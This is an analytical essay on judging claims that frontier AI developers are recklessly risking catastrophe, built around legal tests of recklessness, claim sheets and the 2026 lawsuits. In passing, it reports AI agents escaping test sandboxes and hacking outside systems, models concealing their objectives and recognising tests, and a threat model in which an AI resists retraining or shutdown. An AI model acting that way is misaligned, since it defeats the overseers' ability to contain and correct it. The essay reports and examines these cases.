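# How to evaluate claims that frontier AI developers are recklessly risking catastrophe

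## Who makes the accusation and who rejects it

In 2026 an old argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) became an accusation against particular companies. The accusers hold that the firms building the most powerful AI systems believe these systems could kill or permanently overpower humanity, but keep building them. The most widely seen version came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned on 8 September 2026 from Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote on the social network X. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. By "they" he meant Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he had worked before. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

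Coxon made different accusations against OpenAI and Anthropic. In a thread that CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports at length, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while negligence requires only that a reasonable actor would have taken more care, even if the person was unaware of the risk. Coxon's description of OpenAI's staff therefore sounds closer to negligence. His description of Anthropic is recklessness almost by definition, provided that the risk is substantial and the race does not justify it. Elsewhere in the thread he blurs this distinction by saying that "the people building AI" in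 general believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

His claims were narrower than the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid of what could happen in the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had been at the company for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, which removes one motive for talking up Anthropic's technology but doesn't bear on whether he is right. Gizmodo notes that he also acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe. His testimony describes beliefs and pressures inside two companies but doesn't identify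 a particular rule that was broken. Two current Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of it.

### What the companies build, and why some people expect a catastrophe

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX. A group of nonprofits sued these five in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

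Their main products are large language models. The developer starts with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers and has it predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing and code, correcting the numbers after each error. This is pretraining, Coxon's speciality. Further rounds of training reward the answers and actions that the developer wants. The developer can then give the model tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and let it work through long tasks by itself. People call a model used this way an agent. Nobody writes the rules by which the finished model acts. Engineers can inspect the numbers, but they cannot reliably tell from them what the model will do in a new situation.

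Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said researchers currently have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Loss of control means people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. People eventually contained the agents, so their escape did not amount to full loss of control.

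In rough outline, the argument from there to catastrophe is that training rewards behaviour that looks right to the trainers, so a model can end up with aims that only resemble the intended ones. While the model is less capable than its overseers, this is a minor problem because they notice and retrain it. A model far more capable than its overseers might be able to prevent the retraining, and it would have a reason to, because almost any aim is harder to achieve once someone has switched the model off or given it a different one. Early signs may be hard to catch because of evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Coxon told Axios that such recognition is already "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

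Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work, would leave less time to catch problems because each generation could speed up the next. Progress could become too fast for people to follow, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues, and might lead to a system much more intelligent than any human, with no assurance that it would act in human interests. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, thinks oversight is already failing at the present scale of training. In an interview quoted by NDTV, he said that at the current rate "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them". According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI predicted in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028 and treated it as a goal, while Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain and warned of loss of control.

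Catastrophe, in this dispute, means harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. One route to it is runaway AI. The other, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), is a rogue state or criminal group using AI to do the damage, for instance by creating and spreading a disease. These fears predate the companies. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, reproduced in The Decoder's *Existential risk*, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The accusers and the accused therefore agree on much of the argument above, and most people who reject all of it belong to neither group.

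### The charge, the defence and the denial

The people who call the companies reckless differ in what they criticise and what they want done. Coxon hopes for agreements between companies to slow down and thinks that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities may prove necessary. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, went further in a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a legal ban on such systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, focuses on inconsistency. Speaking as a signatory of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 declaration against Anthropic,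 he said in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting of it to investors as a competitive advantage.

Not every accuser expects extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest, saying the industry is not "being nearly careful enough". The AI commentator Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes Robinson's worries as mundane. That makes Robinson a useful witness, because readers who find talk of superintelligence absurd cannot dismiss him on that ground. It also means that his evidence is about how carefully OpenAI works and has little bearing on whether a catastrophe is likely.

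The companies' defence is that the danger is real but they are not disregarding it. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports the resignation alongside Anthropic's statement that it is acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered one critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing costly decisions the company had made. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, these included delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively, declining to sell to firms based in China and backing export controls. Zvi agrees that the decisions cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. OpenAI argues more generally that society can make AI safe, as it did cars with seatbelts and speed limits. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta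 argues that developers have every reason to prevent harm because they "face significant liability if their models cause harm", but this argument works better for a data breach than for extinction, which would leave no one to sue.

Another defence is that if a careful company stops, a careless one will take the lead, so the careful company has to stay in front. Calvin's list of complaints includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In June the company proposed a global system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. People often conflate this defence with the claim that the company is acting responsibly, but this defence includes a concession that the other claim does not. A company that says it would go more slowly if it were alone has admitted that its present speed is not the one it would choose for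 safety. Coxon attacks the defence on this point, because he thinks that hurrying alignment in this way would take "extraordinary confidence" that no better course exists.

Some people deny that the danger of catastrophe is anywhere near as large as the accusers and the companies say. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, gives the most technical version of this denial. In his post *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he holds that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that enlarging language models will not produce one, and that appealing to recursive self-improvement avoids the question of how to build one. He is disputing a specific step in the argument for catastrophe, the step from present systems to vastly more capable ones, though he asserts that the two are far apart more than he argues for it.

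Other sceptics question the companies' motives. Daily Sabah reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would shut out competitors, and that the French AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued along similar lines. Some critics see the warnings as simple promotion. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount what a company says about its own product, but it isn't evidence that the product is harmless, and a company can profit from a true alarm. President Trump has called the alarm a "hoax" and added that any slowdown would benefit only China. These are separate arguments. The point about China is compatible with the denial if it is about national power, but it can justify running a risk of catastrophe only if that risk exists.

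Some sceptics are also critics of the companies. Newport calls OpenAI's experiments behind the Hugging Face attack "reckless" and "negligent", and compares them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one gets through. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants the government to intervene. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects that focusing on distant threats draws attention away from harms already under way: lost jobs, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Someone persuaded by either critic would reject the claim that the companies are gambling with human survival, but would still have reason to investigate them for other harms.

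### Why the defence and the denial do not add up

An accused company can benefit from both the defence that it is managing the danger and the denial that any catastrophic danger exists. Its supporters sometimes use the two together, even though they contradict each other. Anthropic's reason for staying at the frontier is that someone careless would otherwise build dangerous AI first. That reason assumes such AI can be built, so it fails if Newport is right. Conversely, any proof that Anthropic was wise to hold back a model is a small piece of evidence against Sacks and Trump.

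A lawyer may still argue in the alternative that there was no danger and that, if there was, the client took proper care. This is legitimate as long as nobody pools the evidence for the two arguments. Readers can keep it separate by using likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, a reader starts by giving 40% to the charge (the danger is real and the conduct unjustified), 30% to the defence (the danger is real and the conduct justified) and 30% to the denial. A developer then delays a finished model for months because its own tests worried its staff. The reader thinks this had a 20% chance if the charge is true, 60% if the defence is true and 10% if the denial is true. Researchers also find good evidence that current training methods have reached a ceiling, for which the reader's estimates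 are 10%, 10% and 50%, in the same order. To update, the reader multiplies each starting figure by the matching chances and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| | At the start | After the delay alone | After the ceiling alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 40% | 28% | 18% | 20% |
| Defence | 30% | 62% | 14% | 44% |
| Denial | 30% | 10% | 68% | 37% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Either piece of news alone helps the companies. But a reader who already knows about the ceiling and then learns of the delay should think the charge slightly *more* likely than before, up from 18% to 20%. The delay is evidence that the danger is real, and by then the case for acquittal rested mostly on denying that danger. The rise is small and depends on the invented figures and on treating the two pieces of news as independent, but a supporter who simply counted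 both in the company's favor would have expected a fall.

### The order of the assessment

Most of the procedure follows from the definition of recklessness, which lists what an accuser has to show. The order of the steps matters because an assessor who starts with the excuses will tend to find a level of risk that fits them. An assessor who decides how large the risk was before asking what the developers knew may judge the developers by hindsight. The same steps apply to assertions by accusers and companies.

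1. Split the charge into claims that evidence could confirm or refute. "Gambling with our lives" contains at least a claim about belief, a claim about danger and a claim about conduct, and proof of one leaves the others open.
2. Establish what the developers knew and believed, and when. If they were unaware of the risk, the most an accuser can prove is negligence.
3. Estimate the risk. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, so the estimate has to come from forecasts, tests, incidents and any safety case the developer offers, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The assessor can then set the result against a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity may not proceed.
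4. Compare the conduct with a standard of care: the precautions a reasonable actor would take in the same position. A developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them, is one place to look, though a company that can rewrite its own framework should not be the only one to set the standard.
5. Test the justification. For the argument from rivals the quantity to find is counterfactual risk, the difference between the risk with the company's participation and the risk without it.
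6. Give a verdict claim by claim, with a degree of confidence for each. A developer may have known about a grave danger and had a good reason to go on, or have been careless about a danger that was never grave, and "reckless" is the wrong word for both.

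## Splitting the accusation into claims that can be checked

### What "reckless" means in law

A person who calls a company reckless may have any of several legal definitions in mind, or none. The best-known American definition is in section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. Under that section, a person acts recklessly about a result when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause it. The disregard must also be "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in his place, given what he was doing, why, and what he knew of the circumstances. In the Code, "person" includes a corporation where relevant.

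The same institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the American law on civil wrongs, defines recklessness differently in its section 2. The actor must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same position. The precaution that would remove or reduce the risk must also be so slight a burden, relative to the size of the risk, that failing to take it demonstrates indifference. An accuser who relies on this definition must therefore name a precaution. Stopping training altogether would be a very heavy burden, so the accuser would have to show an enormous risk. Other precautions are easy to take. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in its training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Closing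 such a gap presumably takes a company little effort once somebody has noticed it, so the argument would be about who knew of it and when.

English criminal law puts more weight on what the accused was aware of. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread, causing about £1 million of damage. Under the rule at the time, the boys could be guilty even if they never thought of the danger, as long as it would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, abandoned that rule. A defendant is now reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. The test doesn't require a substantial risk or a gross departure from reasonable conduct. In principle, a developer that knew of a one-in-a-million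 danger could be reckless if taking even that risk was unreasonable.

None of these definitions requires the accused to want the harm. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts purposely when the result is his "conscious object", and knowingly when he is aware that the result is "practically certain". Coxon accuses nobody of either. Negligence under the Code, like recklessness, requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation. The only difference is that a reckless person is aware of the risk. Civil negligence is easier to prove and requires only a lack of ordinary care.

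The hardest line to draw is between recklessness and ordinary risk-taking. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Code's drafters in which a surgeon performs an operation that he knows will very probably kill the patient, but reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon isn't reckless, even though he knows the risk. Anthropic's defence is much the same. It holds that developing frontier AI is dangerous, but that leaving it to careless competitors would be more dangerous for humanity. Its critics would reply that the surgeon didn't make the patient ill, whereas each frontier developer adds to the pressure on the others. The example doesn't settle this dispute, but it shows that an accuser has to prove more than that a developer knew the danger was large.

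### Four questions and the evidence for each

The *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness breaks down into four questions. Did the actor know of the risk? Was the risk substantial? Was taking it unjustified? Did the conduct depart grossly from a proper standard? If the answer to any of these is no, the actor was not reckless in the Code's sense, but may still be open to a charge of negligence or some other complaint.

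The claim that a developer knew of a danger is about what particular people knew at a particular time. Evidence for it includes internal risk assessments, warnings that reached the people who made the decision, and their own statements before they acted. Evidence against it would be records showing that they investigated the danger and honestly concluded it was negligible, or that the warnings never got past junior staff. A chief executive's remark that AI in general might end civilisation is relevant, but it doesn't prove that he saw a danger in the model his company was training at the time.

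Someone may know that an activity is dangerous without ever thinking through what could go wrong. Coxon's description of OpenAI staff who "have not deeply internalized" the stakes could fit such people. They are not quite "unaware", because they have heard the warnings, but they may never have considered the risk long enough to consciously disregard it. The *Model Penal Code*'s definition doesn't clearly cover them. The Restatement's does, if they know facts that would make the risk obvious to someone else in their position. An assessor should say which definition they are using before judging such people.

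Whether a risk is substantial depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability, since the Code refers to the risk's "nature and degree" and sets no numerical threshold. To use an invented figure, a one-in-1,000 chance of denting a car door is trivial, but the same chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. Forecasts, test results and near misses can support a claim that the risk is substantial, while evidence that a necessary step toward the harm is impossible or far off would count against it. The sceptics' arguments address this claim. If Newport is right that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, the accusers' claim about extinction fails because the risk is not substantial, whatever the executives believe.

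Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that the test of awareness is subjective and the test of justification is objective. So a company's sincere belief that it had to take the risk is evidence of its state of mind but doesn't make the risk justified. An accuser could show that the risk was unjustified by pointing to evidence that the company knew of a safer way to get the same benefits and rejected it. The company could answer with evidence that holding back would have left the world at least as exposed. Even with such evidence, deciding whether the risk was justified requires a value judgement. The drafters acknowledged this in the passage that Hawaii State Legislature quotes, which says there is no way to state the final judgement "that does not beg the question in the last analysis".

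A risk can be unjustified without being a gross departure from proper conduct, because reasonable people misjudge close calls. Suppose a developer spends two months testing a model when three would have been right. Skipping the third month was an unjustified risk, but not a gross departure. Skipping the tests entirely because a competitor had announced a launch date would more plausibly be one. The developer's conduct should be compared with a standard from outside the company, and evidence that its precautions were as strict as a careful actor's counts against the charge of recklessness.

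### What to fix before weighing anything

The four questions can only be answered about a particular company, so the accuser has to name one. The accuser also has to name the act, because different dangers arise at different stages. A criminal group that wants help with a pathogen has to get access to a model, so release (or theft) is usually the dangerous step. A model can escape its developer's control much earlier, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A company might be careful about release but careless about training or internal use, and judging only its "deployment" would miss the problem.

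The accuser must also state the harm and the period. Evidence that a developer disregarded the risk of a data breach is not evidence that it disregarded the risk of extinction, although one containment failure may be relevant to both. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026. We can't infer from the pause that it took proper care in July, or from the July attack how it will behave after the pause.

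People most often forget to say which alternative they think the developer's conduct is worse than. A developer could stop for good, wait a year, or keep its schedule and spend more on containment, and each alternative has its own costs and its own effect on competitors. Training a particular model might be justified compared with leaving the field but not compared with waiting six months for better tests. Someone who cites the costs of leaving the field has therefore not answered the claim that the developer should wait.

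### A claim sheet for "gambling with our lives"

The sheet below turns Coxon's accusation into checkable claims about one company, Anthropic. The act is training more capable models and using them internally for AI research, and the period is 1 January to 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned. The harm is a catastrophe before the end of 2030, which matches his talk of the end of the decade. The alternative is a one-year hold on more capable models, with safety research continuing. Another assessor could reasonably make different choices.

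| Claim | Kind | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trained more capable models in the period and used them to speed up AI research | Factual | Release dates, company statements, logs of internal use | Records showing that it trained none or kept them out of research |
| The people who approved this believed it added to the risk of catastrophe | Factual | Their risk assessments, memos and earlier statements | Records of an honest conclusion that it added nothing, or reduced the risk |
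| They considered a one-year hold, or knew that others had proposed it | Factual | Minutes, proposals from staff, replies to critics | No sign that the idea reached them |
| The training and internal use made a catastrophe by the end of 2030 appreciably more likely | Predictive | Failures of control that grow with capability, sound forecasts | Strong evidence of a ceiling on capability, or of control that holds under attack |
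| A one-year hold would have lowered the total risk | Predictive | Signs that competitors would have slowed too, or were far behind | Signs that a less careful developer would have taken the lead |
| The benefits did not justify the added risk | Moral | Arguments about who gains, who bears the danger and whether they agreed to it | Arguments that the gains are large and widely shared, or that holding back endangers more people |
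| Going ahead was a gross departure from what a careful developer would do | Moral, on factual premises | Omission of precautions that comparable industries treat as basic | Precautions as strict as those industries use |

Coxon's testimony mainly bears on the second row. He worked among these people and says they take the danger seriously. He can also report the pressure to race, which is somewhat relevant to the fifth row, but a pretraining researcher who was at the company for four months has no special insight into what its competitors would do. He is entitled to an opinion on the moral rows like anyone else, but his authority on the second row doesn't extend to them.

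The sheet has no row for "gambling" because the word implies a motive, winnings or thrills, that Coxon's accusation doesn't argue for. Anthropic says its motive is to keep less careful developers from leading. That may be self-serving, but showing it to be false would take evidence. Recklessness doesn't depend on greed anyway, since an idealist can be reckless, and a surgeon who operates for the fee isn't reckless if the operation was the patient's best chance.

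"Gambling" also implies known odds. A bet on one number at a single-zero roulette wheel has a 36 in 37 chance of losing, but nobody has a figure like that for AI. An accuser might say that playing without knowing the odds is worse. That could well be right, but it is an argument about acting under ignorance, and the accuser needs to make it openly. I think the most damaging assumption hidden in the metaphor is that a gambler who leaves the table is safe.

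 Anthropic's defence is that nobody would become safe if it left, and the fifth row exists to test that.

### What the lawsuits claim

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX, in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, says the suit is over "cyberattack and catastrophic risks". These risks need to be distinguished, because AI agents have already carried out cyberattacks but have not yet caused a catastrophe.

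According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the plaintiffs allege that the companies have broken California's Unfair Competition Law by putting public health at risk and disrupting people's use of their own property, including computers. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* adds that they call the companies' practices a public nuisance, citing both past incidents and possible future harm. The plaintiffs also say they have had to divert resources from other work, presumably to show that they are entitled to sue, since a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property.

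The plaintiffs can win without proving recklessness. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California courts generally don't require a guilty state of mind for an unlawful or unfair practice unless the underlying law does. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Courts weigh harm against usefulness when deciding what is unreasonable, which overlaps with the question of justification, but the definition doesn't include conscious disregard. Knowledge may still matter. It was central in California's lead paint litigation, and here the plaintiffs' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, accuses the companies of "knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk". The word "reckless" comes from the campaign around the suit. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files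 Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reproduces a press release in which Public Citizen's co-president asks the court to find the companies' "reckless practices unlawful".

A ruling for either side would therefore not settle whether any developer was reckless. A judge might dismiss the case because the plaintiffs lost nothing, or because such a decision belongs to legislators. Meta declined to comment on the filing, and the other four companies did not immediately respond. By mid-November the press had reported no ruling and no formal answer from any of the five.

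State governments have concentrated on OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) treats negligence and gross negligence as separate counts. The negligence count alleges that OpenAI failed to design a safe product, test it adequately and warn people. The gross negligence count adds that the company showed "conscious disregard". As an example, it alleges that Altman personally pushed out a model called ChatGPT-4o without sufficient safety review, while the company ignored precautions that its own scientists had urged. That allegation is far easier to check than "gambling" because it names a company, a person and an act, so documents and witnesses could confirm or refute it.

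On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order against developing any new models without independent safeguards and approval. The motion repeats Coxon's accusation, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The motion was still pending in mid-November. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge had returned the case to state court. Tom's Hardware doubts that an order under Florida's consumer law could reach beyond the state.

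Eight more states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They rely on consumer protection and public nuisance law and want, among other things, to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also says its review of misaligned models has found nothing comparable to the July attack (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*). No court has yet found the states' allegations proven.

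### Errors in splitting the charge

The lawsuits show how easily a word can change meaning between the evidence and the conclusion. Florida's motion calls ChatGPT a "reckless, unacceptably risky product", but a product has no awareness of risk to disregard, so "reckless" here can only mean "dangerous". Under the consumer statute Florida invokes, a violation is "willful" if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, someone who merely should have known is negligent, and most newspaper readers would not expect that person's conduct to be called willful. "Knowingly" is also ambiguous. Platkin's phrase means that the companies know about a *risk*, which is one part of recklessness, but a reader could easily think it means they know a catastrophe will follow.

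An accusation can also shift from one harm to another. Florida's defective design count concerns a chatbot that gives advice about violence and self-harm, but the state also cites the executives' fears of human extinction as a danger that outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. Those fears are mainly about future systems, so they do little to show that a chatbot on sale in 2026 is badly designed. Proof that the chatbot harmed teenagers would likewise be weak evidence that OpenAI is risking extinction. Idaho lists lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" together as results of OpenAI's "reckless behavior", though each needs its own evidence.

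Another error is to treat one company's act as the industry's. When Coxon resigned, Public Citizen correctly reported that he had accused Anthropic and OpenAI. Two months later it joined a suit against five companies in which, CBS News reports, the plaintiffs write that "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". That may be true of all five, but an assessor needs separate evidence about Google, Meta and SpaceXSI, because Coxon's account doesn't cover them and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Companies make the same mistake when they cite the most careful developer's precautions as proof that the industry can regulate itself.

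Defenders of the companies are more likely to demand criminal proof for a judgement about policy. New Jersey has a crime of recklessly creating a risk of widespread injury, and serious injury to five people counts as widespread. According to New Jersey Courts, the prosecution must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt. That rule is sensible when the result may be prison, but a regulator deciding whether to require outside inspections could end up waiting until after the catastrophe if she waits for near-certainty. Suppose she thinks it 40% likely, to invent a figure, that a developer's containment is inadequate. A jury should acquit on that evidence, but she should probably still send the inspectors. She should not announce that the company has been reckless, because a precaution can be justified on much weaker evidence than blame.

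## Finding out what the developers knew and believed

Anyone who calls a developer reckless must show that the people who made its decisions knew of the danger before they made them. Evidence of what someone knew deserves more trust if a false statement would have harmed that person, or if the person was writing to colleagues rather than the public.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Internal documents are the best evidence, because people write memos and emails to get work done, usually without expecting a stranger to read them, and the dates show who knew what and when. A few became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. So the argument that rivals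 will build AI anyway predates the company. But people flatter each other in private too, and Altman was courting a rich man who already feared AI. Outsiders also usually see such documents only after a litigant or leaker has selected them.

Sworn testimony and securities filings come next, because lying in them carries penalties. An oath adds the most reliability to statements about past facts. It adds little to opinions about the future, which are hard to prove false. A witness can also always say that she doesn't know.

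A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, called an S-1, which contains the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a misleading statement in the filing without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that underwrite the sale may be liable too. An investor who loses money can sue over a danger that the company left out, but hardly anyone can sue over a warning that never came true, so lawyers include every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. The State of AI was therefore half right when it argued, before Anthropic's prospectus came out, that the company had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with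 unusually few consequences, and that a signed filing would be different. A general warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks the danger is, while an account of something that has already happened is much stronger evidence.

System cards are reports that developers publish with new models, describing what they tested and how the model behaved. They are detailed, and outsiders can repeat some of the tests on the released model, but the developer chooses which tests to run and what to publish. One Anthropic risk report, a similar document that assesses how much catastrophic risk the company's systems pose, has a redacted appendix.

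Statements by named employees carry weight because the employees risk their reputations, and sometimes their jobs, by making them, though each employee sees only part of the company. Interviews with executives are weaker evidence than they seem, because executives improvise their answers and reporters shorten them. Anonymous reports are the weakest of the three because the reader can't judge the source's position or grudges, although a good outlet may have done so. If an anonymous source supplies a genuine document, the document is better evidence than the source's word. An assessor using a collection of testimonies, such as the ones on frominside.ai that Reuters reported on, should find out whether anyone verified where the writers worked and how the collectors found them.

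### What insiders have said

Dario Amodei's estimate is the most quoted and one of the vaguest. He said at a conference in Washington in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In a 2023 podcast interview, he had given a range of 10% to 25% for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, including one caused by people or states misusing AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the same range as his probability that AI "destroys humanity". That is narrower than what he said, because a permanent world dictatorship that ruled using AI would presumably count as things going really badly even though humanity would survive.

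Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was more exact. Nolan reported on 9 September 2026 that Hubinger had responded to Coxon's resignation by writing, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the probability at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he also stressed that the risk from current models was low. He feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Anyone who cites Hubinger to argue that Anthropic was reckless to train a particular model in 2026 therefore has to explain how that model brings such superintelligence closer, for instance by speeding up AI research.

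Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity the same week, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He had no survey to support this. If he is right, the people with the most power to stop are also the most aware of the danger, so it is hard to excuse them on the grounds of ignorance.

Former employees have given higher figures. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports what Coxon and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told the New York City Council in October.

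| Who | When | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, misuse included | None given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | October 2026 | About one in three | AI takeover | None reported |
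| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | October 2026 | Above 50% | Humanity loses control, with extinction possible | None reported; "on the current path" |

These people disagree less than it appears from the figures, because an AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. None of the figures is a company's official estimate.

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, describes the danger more generally. In it, Anthropic says that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic acknowledges that this concern exists even "within our organization", as Nolan notes. It says it works to reduce such risks,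 but "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" (quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

The specific admissions in Anthropic's IPO filing are better evidence of what the company knew than the length of its risk section, which much of the coverage dwelt on. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors against 15,600 in Meta's filing, but many of Anthropic's concern computing contracts, customers and a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security tests, though it found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their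 objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Given these disclosures, Anthropic's directors can hardly claim that they were unaware of the problems.

Even so, the filing may understate what people inside the company believe. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Hubinger's estimate supports him, since it puts the chance that everyone dies at 10%, while the filing says only that harm "could" occur.

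### Four companies under oath

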